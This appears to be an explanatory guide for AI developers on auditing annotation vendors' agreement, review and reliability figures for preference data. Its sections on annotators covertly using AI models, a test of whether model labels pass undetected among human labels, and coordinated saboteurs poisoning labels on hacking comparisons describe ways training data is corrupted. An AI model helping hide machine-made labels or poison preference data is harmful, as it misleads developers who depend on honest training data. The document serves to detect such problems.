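A vendor can also appear to improve by changing the coefficient between reports. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators answered a yes-or-no question about 120 episodes of AI agents at work. They agreed on 74.2% of the episodes, with a kappa of 0.306 and an AC1 of 0.595. A vendor that reported kappa one month and AC1 the next could show a score nearly twice as high for identical labels. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, found an even larger gap for one set of labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 and an AC1 of 0.88. Both studies name the coefficients and report them side by side. A client who has the coefficient's name and the full table of label counts for each month can calculate the same measure for both.

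### Poor figures in published datasets

Many bad agreement figures have innocent explanations. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which mentioned human annotation or validation. Among the papers with human annotators, 156 used a measure of agreement. Papers gave the value without interpreting it 52% of the time, and in ten cases they did not clearly name the measure. Some reported Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, although they had collected more than two labels per item. Others called values below 0.3 "reasonable", or wrote kappas as percentages, which readers can mistake for raw percentage agreement.

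When authors calculated agreement on a subset, about half the values came from 200 items or fewer. At 73% agreement, a random sample of 200 has a margin of error of about six percentage points, but Klie and colleagues found no paper that gave a confidence interval.

They also describe a large underestimate of the error rate in TACRED, a dataset for classifying relations expressed in text. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Another team later checked every item and found that 23.9% were. With 300 items, chance is very unlikely to explain such a large gap, so the two teams probably also differed in how they chose items or judged errors.

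The study did not investigate motives, and academics also benefit from data that looks reliable. But authors gain little by not naming a coefficient or reporting it as a percentage, so carelessness is the more likely explanation for many of these faults. One researcher classified all the papers, and industry datasets were mostly unavailable. The sample came from leading venues and favored popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues expect it to make practice look better than it is.

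A developer should therefore ask the vendor about a missing count before making accusations. If every correction over many deliveries lowers the agreement figure, carelessness becomes a less convincing explanation, because honest mistakes should sometimes understate agreement.

### When filtering is legitimate quality control

A vendor accused of selective reporting can answer that removing bad data is its job. Published practice supports this up to a point. Klie and colleagues count 29 papers that filtered items by agreement and 39 that removed annotators for poor work. They advise finding out why people disagreed before removing anything, and prefer improving the guidelines for difficult cases, because filtering can make a dataset less varied. For preference data, removing disputed comparisons may leave a reward model with mostly easy ones to learn from.

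The defense holds if the vendor fixed and dated the rule in advance and discloses the figures from before and after filtering. A suitable rule might exclude comparisons in which one answer failed to load, or annotators who score below 85% on hidden test questions. Fixing the rule in advance prevents the vendor from trying several filters and keeping the one that gives 91%. But a vendor could announce in advance that it will drop most disagreements, so the client still needs the unfiltered figure. A vendor that chose the rule afterwards but discloses both figures has not deceived the client, who should rely on the unfiltered 73%.

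*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports agreement from both before and after recalibration. For the question described above, the annotators initially agreed on only 65.0% of the episodes. After recalibration, they independently labeled all 120 again and agreed on 74.2%. *Gold vs. Translation* calculates agreement from the labels as they stood before a later review assisted by a language model, so corrections made in that review could not raise the figure.

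The vendor in the running example set no rule in advance and disclosed only the higher figure, so it cannot defend its 91% as quality control.

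## Agreement between labels that were not made independently

Asking how many items an agreement figure covers will catch a vendor that drops disagreements, but not one whose annotators knew each other's answers. If its annotators did, the vendor in the running example could report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 on all 1,000 double-labeled comparisons, and a client who recalculated the figures from the labels on file would get the same result.

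| What happened | Items counted | Matches | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judged independently (the true records) | 1,000 | 730 | 73% | 0.46 |
| The vendor left out 200 disagreements | 800 | 730 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Annotators turned 182 of the 270 disagreements into matches after discussion | 1,000 | 912 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Second annotators copied 675 labels, about 68% | 1,000 | 912 | 91% | 0.82 |

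### What the coefficients assume

Every agreement coefficient rests on the assumption that two people judged the item without knowing each other's answer. In 1960, Cohen made this a condition of using kappa. People who read a high kappa as a sign of reliability assume that the matches beyond chance occurred because both annotators read the same two answers, applied the same guidelines and came to the same view. If one annotator knew the other's choice, that knowledge may have caused the extra matches instead, and the formula can't separate the two causes.

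In an extreme case, the first annotator tosses a coin for each comparison and the second copies the result. They agree 100% of the time and kappa is 1, although neither annotator has read any of the text. Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and AC1 would also be 1, because they too correct only for labels that match by coincidence.

Estimating accuracy from agreement also assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. A client who believed the 91% would estimate that each annotator is right about 95% of the time, and would expect about 425 wrong labels among the 9,000 comparisons that only one person labeled. The true records imply about 84% accuracy and 1,450 wrong labels. Changing answers on the 1,000 double-labeled items does not improve the labels on the other 9,000.

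Annotators can share training and guidelines and still be independent in this sense. Shared training can give them the same bias, but it also makes them agree because they understand the task in the same way, which is what the client wants. They stop being independent when one learns the other's answer to an item, or when both take the answer from the same source.

### Answers changed after discussion

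Annotators often have good reason to discuss a disagreement. One may have noticed a factual error that the other missed, so discussing it can produce a better final label. But once they have talked, their matching labels are no longer evidence that two people would reach the same answer separately.

Suppose all 270 disputed comparisons have a right answer, and the annotators settle 182 of them. Before the discussion, those 182 comparisons have one wrong label each, or 182 in total. If the annotator with the better argument always wins, the discussion removes all of them. If the more forceful annotator wins and is right half the time, both labels end up right on 91 comparisons and wrong on the other 91, so there are still 182 wrong labels. Agreement rises to 91.2% in both cases.

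The Guardian reported in September 2025 that raters who worked on Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic held "consensus meetings" about their answers. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Time pressure may have made it easier to give in. One rater described pressure to work faster, according to *AI Grunt Work*, a Futurism article about the Guardian's investigation.

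GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that the raters provide outside feedback that helps it measure how well its systems work, but that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Google did not say how raters settled their differences.

One worker's account can't show how common the bullying was. It is evidence that some raters lost their independence, but not that GlobalLogic gave Google a false report. Google may have known about the meetings or asked for them, and no one has alleged that GlobalLogic presented agreement reached in a meeting as agreement between independent raters.

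### Correction by a third annotator

*AIMS.AU* (Bora, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes a legitimate way to combine independent labels with later correction. The dataset covers the statements that large companies must publish under Australia's Modern Slavery Act about forced labor in their operations and supply chains. The researchers hired a private annotation company, and two of its annotators independently read each of 4,657 statements and marked the sentences relevant to each of eight questions. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of sentences both annotators had marked by the number at least one had marked. If each annotator marked ten sentences and eight were the same, the overlap would be 8 out of 12, or 0.67. When a statement fell below the target overlap, a third annotator corrected its labels.

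The annotators worked separately, and the researchers compared their answers before anyone made corrections, which preserved the evidence of how much the annotators had originally agreed. The average overlap was 0.73 and the average kappa was 0.74. The hardest question, about what a company was doing to reduce its risks, had an overlap of 0.53 and a kappa of 0.58. The question about whether a company had consulted the businesses it owns had an overlap of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.86.

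Bora and colleagues list one overlap score and one kappa for each question, rather than separate values for before and after correction. A reader who wants to know how reliable the hired annotators were needs the values from before correction, because the third annotator worked only on the statements with the least overlap. Correcting those statements raises the average without making the original labels any more reliable.

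If a third person rules on 182 of the 270 disputed comparisons in the running example and the software writes each ruling into both annotators' columns, agreement rises from 73% to 91.2%. If the third person rules on every disputed comparison, agreement reaches 100%, whether the annotators started at 73% or 55%. Agreement after correction therefore mainly measures how much of the correcting the vendor has finished.

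The client can use the 73% to decide how far to trust a label from one person, which is all it has for 9,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. It can use the 91.2% to see that 88 of the double-labeled comparisons are still in dispute. A vendor should report both figures and say which is which, because a client who sees only "91% agreement" will probably take it for agreement between independent annotators.

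The hired annotators' mistakes were mostly omissions, so for training, Bora and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if either annotator had marked it. To make answer keys for testing models, their own experts labeled two sets of 50 statements and discussed any disagreements until they settled them. Discussion suits an answer key, which needs the best available label for each item and doesn't have to show how often people agree when they label independently.

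### Copied labels

An annotator can also copy a colleague's answer without discussion. The labeling tool may display the earlier label, or annotators may share answers in a group chat. Some copy to save time, and others because the vendor penalizes people who disagree with their colleagues too often.

If the second annotator copies a share c of the labels and judges the rest independently, the expected agreement is

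c + (1 − c) × 0.73

If 675 of 1,000 labels are copied, the formula gives 91.2% agreement. The 675 copies match automatically, and about 237 of the other 325 comparisons match through honest judgment. Replacing the honest agreement rate of 0.73 in the formula with the true kappa of 0.46 gives a kappa of about 0.82.

About 493 of the 675 copied labels would have matched anyway, and the other 182 would have been disagreements. That is the same number as in the discussion example, but the loss is worse. After a discussion, the vendor may still have the first-pass labels and can calculate the 73% from them. An annotator who copies never makes an independent second judgment, so no log can contain one, and the client would have to pay someone else to label the items again.

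Copying also hides sabotage. In the earlier example, agreement on comparisons about breaking into computers fell from 73% to about 50%, which an honest vendor or a careful client would notice. If second annotators copied 68% of the labels, agreement on those comparisons would be about 84%, against 91% elsewhere in the batch. Only about 100 of those comparisons are double-labeled, so the margin of error on the 84% is about seven percentage points, and the client could easily attribute the gap to chance.

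A vendor can prevent the simplest kind of copying by hiding each label until the other annotator has submitted theirs, but this doesn't stop annotators from sharing answers outside the tool. If a manager has a script fill in the second annotator's labels, those records are fabricated rather than copied, because no second person was involved.

### One person with two accounts

Labeling software can prevent an account from receiving the same comparison twice, but it may not detect that two accounts belong to one person. Someone paid by the item has a reason to open a second account, because it brings in more work.

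When one person produces both labels on a comparison, agreement between the labels measures only that person's consistency. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will agree with themselves 100% of the time. The report appears to describe two people, but it doesn't show the client whether anyone else would choose the same answers.

One person labeling from two accounts hardly affects the overall agreement rate. Suppose the vendor has 40 accounts and assigns each of 1,000 double-labeled comparisons to two of them at random. There are 780 possible pairs of accounts, so that person would supply both labels on only one or two comparisons. If five people ran all 40 accounts, eight each, the same person would supply both labels on about 18% of the comparisons. If people matched their own earlier answers 97% of the time, overall agreement would then rise from 73% to about 77%.

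For duplicate accounts to produce 91% agreement, the same person would have to supply both labels on about three quarters of the comparisons. Random assignment would almost never do that with so many accounts, so someone at the vendor would probably have had to arrange the assignments. A few duplicate accounts give a client reason to doubt the vendor's identity checks, but they don't explain the 91%.

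### Two annotators and one AI model

Two annotators who work in different countries and never see each other's answers are still not independent if both paste the comparison into the same AI model and accept its choice. Each could truthfully say that they had not copied from a colleague. The vendor may not know that they used the model, and would then honestly report an agreement figure that means much less than it appears to.

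The effect on agreement is small at first. Suppose each annotator relies on the model for a share m of the comparisons, chosen independently, and that the model always gives the same answer to the same comparison. Suppose also that it agrees with an honest annotator 73% of the time, as often as another person would. The two labels then match automatically only where both annotators used the model, and agreement is

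0.73 + 0.27 × m²

If annotators use the model for 30% of their work, or about 3,000 of the 10,000 labels, agreement rises to only about 75%, a change that could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000. Agreement reaches 80% when the model supplies half of the labels, and 91% when it supplies about 82%. An ordinary agreement figure is therefore not evidence that people did the work.

Some contractors do use AI in this way. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, is based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their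 work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies workers for AI training. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* notes that 404 Media's report contains no detailed reply from OpenAI.

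These accounts are anonymous and don't give a rate. "Tons" could mean 1% of a large workforce or 20%, and it doesn't count anyone who avoided detection. The accusations are also about individual contractors, whom the companies removed, not about a vendor's agreement figures.

The instructions for reviewers, who check other contractors' work, show how hard it is to detect AI use. According to Cox, one document forbids AI-detection software because it is unreliable. It tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern and not to tell contractors what made them suspicious, because that would help contractors hide their AI use. The signs include repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI writing, and very fast work. Most of these appear only in written feedback. A preference comparison may require only a single click, which leaves no wording or punctuation to examine, and a contractor can avoid looking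 too fast by waiting.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. Such choices would lower agreement if a second annotator worked independently, because the two labels would often differ, but not if the second annotator copied the first.

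AI assistance may improve the data on some tasks, since, as a vendor might argue, a good model makes fewer mistakes than a tired person. But a client that wanted a model's labels could have bought them directly for much less, and it may already have found the model inadequate. Bora and colleagues hired people because language models had performed poorly in their early experiments. They later scored models on finding relevant sentences, using a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed sentences and wrongly marked ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.60 with instructions alone, while Llama 3.2, a small model trained on the hired workers' labels, scored 0.72. Newer models might do better than GPT-4o. Still, if the workers had secretly taken their answers from such a model, the researchers would have paid for labels they had decided not to use.

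### Telling model-made labels from human ones

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, tested whether a model's labels would stand out among those of human annotators. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label 100 items from each of two public datasets. In one, people had rated movies from 1 to 5. In the other, crowdworkers had judged the truthfulness of political statements about COVID-19 on a three-level scale.

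They calculated Krippendorff's alpha for a group of 19 people who labeled the movies and a group of 43 who labeled the political statements. They then replaced one person's labels with the model's, recalculated alpha, restored the person's labels and did the same for the next person. To see how much the results varied by chance, they repeated the calculations on hundreds of random samples of 40 items. As a control, they replaced people's labels with random ones.

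The researchers used an equivalence test rather than an ordinary significance test of whether the model changed alpha. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the change is too large to ignore, so a low p-value is evidence that the change is negligible. They based the limit for "negligible" on how much alpha differed between two separate groups of people who had labeled the same items.

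| | Movie ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha with people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with the model in one person's place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha with random labels in one person's place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| p-value for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The model passed for movie ratings but failed for political statements. The researchers suggest that movie ratings draw on widely shared opinions that the model had learned in training, while fact-checking depends more on each person's knowledge and beliefs. The model also avoided "true" and "false" and gave ratings near the middle of the scale.

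The failure means only that the test could not establish that the change was negligible, even though alpha moved by just 0.002. It doesn't mean that anyone could have spotted the model. Agreement was also a weak measure here because the people barely agreed with one another, and the researchers show mathematically that replacing one annotator has less effect as the group grows. On the political statements, random labels also failed the test, but with a p-value of 0.092 they came closer to passing than the model did.

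This one small model isn't enough to show that AI labels are undetectable in general, but the study doesn't support a vendor's claim that normal agreement proves people did the work. The researchers also never measured how closely two annotators match when both rely on the same model, which is the case that matters most for double-labeled items. They assumed that the people had labeled independently, and they replaced only one at a time.

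## Review rates, pass rates and annotator reliability scores

The agreement figure covers only the 1,000 comparisons that two people labeled. As evidence of the quality of the rest of the batch, the vendor in the running example reports that a second person reviewed 20% of the items and that 98% of those passed. The review log has matching totals of 2,000 reviews, 1,960 approvals and 40 failures, but it also shows that the reviewer approved 1,400 comparisons within five seconds of opening them. The two answers in each of those comparisons totaled about 400 words, which most people need well over a minute to read.

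Excluding those 1,400 approvals, the vendor reviewed only 600 items, or 6% of the delivery. All 40 failures are among the 600, so the failure rate is 6.7% instead of 2%.

### What the percentages leave out

Besides review and pass rates, a vendor may report a correction rate (the share of reviewed items whose label the reviewer changed) and a reliability score for each annotator. Even if all four are calculated correctly, the client may still not know how accurate the labels are.

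| Figure | What it counts | What the client still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Review rate | Delivered items that a second person reportedly checked | Who checked them, how the vendor chose them, and whether it counted an item twice if two people reviewed it |
| Pass rate | Reviewed items that the reviewer accepted | Whether the reviewer saw the original label, and whether the figure comes from before or after correction |
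| Correction rate | Reviewed items whose label the reviewer changed | Whether it includes items that the reviewer sent back for someone else to redo |
| Reliability score | How far to trust one annotator's labels | What the vendor compared the labels with, and on how many items |

The pass rate can depend heavily on which items the vendor reviews. Suppose the vendor's best annotators labeled 4,000 comparisons and got 2% wrong, and everyone else labeled 6,000 and got 10% wrong. If the vendor reviews 2,000 items, all from the first group, it will report a pass rate of about 98% for a batch in which 6.8% of the labels are wrong.

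Reviewers can raise the pass rate to 100% by correcting failed items. If they fail 40 of 2,000 items, then fix and approve them, the log ends with 2,000 approvals. The pass rate for the annotators' own work is still 98%, because the 100% shows only that the reviewers finished their corrections.

"Reviewed" can also mean very different amounts of effort. Manzini, Perali and colleagues note in *Looks Can be Deceiving* (2026) that the makers of xBD, a dataset of satellite images of disaster damage, checked every label for obvious errors and had experts review a random 4%. A vendor with the same process could truthfully report a review rate of either 100% or 4%.

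### Approvals that took less than five seconds

If the 600 real reviews were a random sample, about 630 of the other 9,400 items would also have failed a real review. A client who believed the report would expect only about 160 failures, or 2% of the 8,000 items the vendor says were not reviewed.

Fast approvals also make review less effective against sabotage. In the earlier example with 500 reversed labels, a careful review of 2,000 items lowered the pass rate from 98% to about 93%. If the reviewer reads only 600 of them, they find about 30 reversed labels, and the reported pass rate falls only to 96.5%.

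The vendor could object that easy items don't need a minute. If one answer is blank or breaks off mid-sentence, a reviewer can see at a glance which is better. The timer can also be misleading, because a reviewer might read twenty comparisons on one screen and then click "approve" twenty times in a row.

People do sometimes work this fast. Manzini and colleagues studied volunteers who labeled building damage in aerial images and took a median of 1.3 to 2 seconds per building, depending on the type of image. But looking at a roof takes less time than reading two answers, and the volunteers' quick work was not clearly reliable, since a committee later changed 37% of their satellite labels.

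The results of the fast reviews also count against the vendor. If the 1,400 items were like the other 600, a careful reviewer would have failed about 93 of them, and this reviewer failed none. This could have an innocent explanation, because approval takes one click while a rejection may require a written reason, which would make every rejection slow. The client can test that explanation by having someone else review 100 randomly chosen fast approvals. About seven failures would suggest that the original reviewer hadn't read them. If all 100 passed, the failure rate among the fast approvals would probably be below 3%, which would support the vendor.

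The true figures depend on how many of the fast approvals were real reviews:

| Fast approvals that were real reviews | Items really reviewed | Share of the delivery | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 6% | 6.7% |
| Half | 1,300 | 13% | 3.1% |
| All | 2,000 | 20% | 2.0% |

The vendor reported the last row, which is the most favorable to it. If the manager who wrote the report knew that reviewers were clicking without reading, the 20% figure is falsified. If the manager copied the total from the software without knowing this, it was an honest error, although the reviewers were still deceiving the vendor.

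A minimum time per item doesn't ensure that reviewers read the item, because they can just wait for the time to pass. Facebook's contract moderators had such a minimum and were required to watch at least fifteen seconds of each video, according to Pixel Envy's *Interviews with Contract Moderators for Facebook Describe PTSD*.

### What an honest reviewer misses

Even the 6.7% may be too low, since the true records imply that about 16% of individual labels are wrong. A reviewer who sees the annotator's choice and only has to approve it may let many of those errors through.

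In the aerial study, Manzini and colleagues measured how much was left to change after an ordinary review. They analyzed 74,128 damage labels on images from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites, covering nine disasters. Of the 187 annotators, 172 were high-school students, who got about seven minutes of instruction and then feedback from the organizers during the first 45 minutes of labeling. One reviewer checked each image and could approve it, correct it or send it to a different annotator. A committee then reviewed all the labels again.

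| Image source | Original labels that differed from the committee's | Reviewed labels that the committee changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | Unknown | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 36.95% | 20.86% |

The single review reduced the difference by less than half for both crewed aircraft and satellites. The reviewers' main failing was making too few corrections, as most of the committee's changes were to buildings they had left alone. When a reviewer had changed a label, the committee kept the reviewer's version 83.0% of the time for crewed aircraft and 77.2% for satellites.

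The first review ended only when reviewers had approved every image. A vendor with this workflow could therefore report a 100% review rate and a 100% pass rate, even though a committee later changed a fifth of the satellite labels. The drone row has a gap because the labeling software did not keep the labels from before review, and the researchers noticed only after the reviewers had finished.

The committee's labels may themselves be wrong, so the number of changes it made is not an exact count of errors. Some changes may also be unrelated to the reviewers, because when a building spanned several images with different labels, the researchers' software kept the most severe one before passing it to the committee. That can't explain most of the changes, since the committee raised damage ratings more often than it lowered them. Student volunteers looking at roofs are also doing a very different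 task from paid annotators comparing text, so the percentages won't carry over to preference data, although the tendency to leave a label unchanged might.

### Layered audits at Cognizant

A client can put its own staff into the review process, as Facebook did with Cognizant, a contractor that moderated content for it. Moderators decided whether posts broke Facebook's rules, and their "accuracy" was the rate at which auditors agreed with those decisions.

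*The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019) describes how moderators' decisions were checked at Cognizant's Phoenix site. Each week, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions. A Cognizant quality assurance worker reviewed them, and Facebook employees then audited some of that worker's decisions. The site scored around 92% against a target of 95%. Cognizant's Tampa site had a target of 98%, which Outsource Accelerator describes as contractual. Tampa scored 92%, the lowest of Facebook's North American sites, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay's summary of a second investigation that Newton published in June 2019.

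This design was better than the one in the running example because the client chose the sample and checked the auditors' work, but it still measured only agreement. One moderator, who called the number "fake," told Newton that a decision to allow an obvious sale of heroin counted as correct if the auditor also allowed it.

The samples were also too small for how managers used them. Moderators who scored below 95% risked losing their jobs, but with 55 audited decisions a week, someone whose true accuracy was exactly 95% would score below that in about half of all weeks. Moderators could appeal an error and get the point back, so their final scores also depended on how many appeals they won.

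That gave them a reason to pressure auditors. Cognizant prohibited moderators from lobbying quality assurance workers, but two people who had done that job told Newton it happened regularly. One said that moderators had tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year, waiting by his car and threatening to beat him, and that he began carrying a gun to work. Cognizant said it would investigate the safety and management problems the workers had described.

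These accounts show that auditors were under pressure, but not that anyone falsified a score. Both sites reported results below their targets, which a vendor inventing its figures would have little reason to do. In late 2019 Cognizant announced that it would leave content moderation. Newton's *Facebook content moderation vendor quits the business after Verge investigations* links the decision to reports about working conditions, not to disputed accuracy figures.

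### The dispute over Scale AI's work for Google

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes a June 2025 report in the magazine Inc. on internal documents from Scale AI. The documents concern "Bulba Experts", a program to train Google's AI systems that Scale AI was supposed to staff with specialists. They describe large amounts of "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024. The term covered gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by ChatGPT-style models.

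A former queue manager, whose job was to review and approve contributors' work, said that nobody ran background checks or verified the degrees clients had asked for. Spammers could get away with submitting garbage because there were too few people to track them down. The manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in a single allocation of workers. Other former contractors said that many spammers got paid, and that some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

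Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies. Its spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

The two accounts are compatible because the former workers described the work submitted to Scale AI, while the company made a claim about the work it delivered. Suppose 30% of submissions were spam. If the safeguards removed 95% of the spam and kept all the honest work, about 2% of the delivered items would be spam. If they removed 70%, about 11% would be. Scale AI could say it had safeguards in either case.

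Settling the dispute would require tracing individual submissions from the contributor to the file Google received, including every review and rejection. Records of which accounts Scale AI banned, and when, would show whether it also removed those accounts' earlier work. Because rejection records contain only the spam that someone caught, an independent reader would also have to examine a random sample of the delivered items.

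None of these records is public. The published evidence, which comes from internal documents and former workers, gives good reason to doubt the checks on contributors but includes no estimate of how much spam reached Google. Landymore's summary includes no allegation that Scale AI gave Google a false review rate or pass rate.

### AI systems as first reviewers

Supervisors on the Google program were advised to screen submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text. Some vendors now also use AI to judge the work itself. TELUS Digital, a labeling vendor, describes a "QC agent" in which several language models score each submission and then vote. The software breaks a submission into small parts, such as the steps of a mathematical proof, and sends low-scoring work back to its author with comments. TELUS Digital says human experts review tasks before completion, but it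 also offers a "QC agent only" option that automates review entirely.

With such a system, a vendor can report a 100% review rate even though no second person has looked at any of the work. The time test also stops working, because a language model can read a comparison in a few seconds.

In TELUS Digital's system, authors can ask for feedback while they work and revise until the submission passes, which also changes what the pass rate means. A high final pass rate may show that they improved the work, or that they learned what the models accept. TELUS Digital reports that work checked by the agent passed a client's criteria 95% of the time in one batch and 85% in another. It doesn't give the number of tasks or the pass rate for similar work done without the agent.

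AI review can still be better than the vendor's review in the running example. Suppose about 670 of the 10,000 labels would fail a careful human review, and a model checks all of them, catches half of the bad ones and raises no false alarms. After correction, about 335 bad labels remain, compared with about 630 after the human review that actually covered 600 items. The result is worse if the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators, as it might when they used a similar model to choose their answers. A panel of different models reduces this risk, unless they all miss the same errors.

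A vendor can avoid ambiguity in its review rate by reporting AI and human review separately, for example "a model checked 10,000 items and people checked 600". The client also needs to know which model the vendor used and what score counted as a pass, because the vendor can raise the pass rate by lowering that score.

### How vendors score annotators

Reliability scores, like pass rates, are only as trustworthy as the answers used to check the labels. Vendors can compare an annotator's labels with known answers, reviewers' decisions or other annotators' labels.

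The most direct way to measure an annotator's reliability is to include tasks with known answers, such as Scale AI's hidden "golden" tasks. An annotator who gets 45 of 50 right scores 90%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The method fails if annotators can recognize the test items or share the answers. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that tasks such as translating a paragraph have many equally good answers, so no single known answer can serve as a test.

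A score based on reviewers' decisions can be inaccurate if the reviewers do their job badly. Suppose a reviewer is assigned 100 of an annotator's labels but reads only 30, fails two of those, and approves the remaining 70 unread. The annotator's score is 98%, but only 93% of the labels the reviewer read passed.

Vendors can calculate the third kind of score cheaply because it needs no answer key or reviewer. The simplest version is the share of an annotator's labels that match the majority. It gives every annotator's labels equal weight, so a good annotator in a careless group gets a bad score.

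### The Dawid-Skene model

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a solution to a medical version of this problem, in which several doctors' records of the same patients disagreed and nobody knew the true answers. Their model estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together. AWS uses a variant of the method in its labeling service to classify text and images, and Toloka, a labeling platform, includes the method in its software.

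The calculation usually starts from a rough guess and improves it:

1. Take the majority label on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate how common each answer is, and how often each annotator chooses each option when a given answer is right.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

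Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(answer k | labels) ∝ π_k × Π θ_j(k, y_j)

Here π_k is the share of items whose true answer is k, y_j is the label annotator j gave, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the probability that annotator j gives that label when the true answer is k. The product runs over everyone who labeled the item. An annotator's reliability score is the estimated share of items they label correctly.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example in which the model overrules a majority. Answer 1 is right for 20% of items and answer 2 for 80%. Two annotators choose 1 and a third chooses 2. When 1 is right, the first two choose it 75% and 65% of the time, but they also choose it 40% and 30% of the time when 2 is right. The third annotator chooses 2 on 80% of the items where it is right and on only 10% of the others. The two products are

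Answer 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Answer 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Dividing each by their sum gives answer 2 a probability of 89%, although two of the three annotators chose answer 1. Answer 2 is more likely because it is more common and because the third annotator is more accurate.

The model copes well with annotators who click at random, because their choices don't depend on the right answer and their labels cancel out of the calculation. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) reports that the model can pick out the experts even when most annotators are spammers of this kind and majority voting fails. In another case the paper describes, majority voting does better because the batch mixes two types of item, and the model may mislabel one type after giving most weight to annotators who are expert only in the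 other.

The model also needs many overlapping labels. The invented batch has 2,000 labels on double-labeled items, so if 40 annotators produced them, each has on average only 50 that the model can compare with another annotator's.

### Scores that reward coordination

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Coordinated annotators violate that assumption, and the model can reward them for it.

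Suppose five annotators label every comparison about breaking into computers. Three have agreed always to choose the answer that complies, which is always wrong under the client's guidelines. The other two work honestly and are right 84% of the time. The wrong answer wins every majority vote, so after the first round the three saboteurs score 100% and the honest annotators score 16%. In the next round, the model treats a label from an annotator who scored 16% as evidence for the opposite answer, so it settles on the saboteurs' answers with near certainty.

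Saboteurs who behave normally on other topics are harder to spot. The hacking comparisons might be a tenth of the work, with all five annotators right 84% of the time on the rest. The saboteurs would then score about 86% overall and the honest annotators about 77%, so a vendor that dismissed its lowest scorers would dismiss the honest annotators.

Annotators who coordinate can raise their reliability scores even when they are a minority. Suppose five annotators are each right 84% of the time, the right answer is equally often A or B, and two of the five share their answers, so they always match, even when they are wrong. The majority answer is then the pair's answer unless all three of the others disagree with it. After the first round, the pair scores 90% and the other three score 83%. The higher score gives the pair more weight in the next round, which raises its score again. In a large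 batch, the calculation ends with the pair at 100% and the independent annotators at 73%, although all five are equally accurate. This happens because the model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, so it can account for two people who never disagree only by treating both as always right.

Simulations also show that reliability weighting can fail. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool, a vote weighted by reliability was less accurate than a plain majority vote. More sophisticated statistical methods performed well until the share reached about 35%, though their results varied more between runs as the number of saboteurs grew.

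Coordination between annotators may be visible in who agrees with whom. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, use that pattern to divide annotators into two groups. But to tell which group is honest, they need either one annotator they already trust or the assumption that most annotators are honest. Steinhardt and colleagues explain that if fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the dishonest ones can produce ratings with exactly the same structure as honest ratings but attached to the wrong items, so the labels alone can't show which group is honest.

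The proposed solution is for the client to rate some items itself and see which group it agrees with. The client needs to rate relatively few items, and the number does not grow with the size of the dataset. These ratings have to come from outside the vendor, since a manager there could belong to the coordinated group.

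## The raw records a developer needs from the vendor

With the right records, the client in the running example could have found the 200 missing disagreements and the 1,400 five-second approvals by counting. A partial log would have appeared to confirm the vendor's report, because the 800 remaining double-labeled items show exactly 91% agreement and a list of reviews without times contains exactly 2,000 entries. The client therefore has to know which records each figure depends on before it orders the work.

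### The records behind each figure

| Figure in the report | Records needed to calculate it again |
|---|---|
| Agreement and kappa | Every first-pass label, with its item, a stable code for the annotator and the time of submission; the list of items the vendor assigned to two people; the name of the coefficient |
| Review rate | Every review, with its item, the reviewer's code, and the times when the reviewer opened and closed it; the list of all delivered items |
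| Pass rate | Every review, with the decision and the label before and after; any reviews the vendor discarded |
| Correction rate | Every changed label, before and after, with who changed it and when |
| Reliability score | The formula and all its inputs, such as answers to test questions, reviewers' decisions or other annotators' labels |

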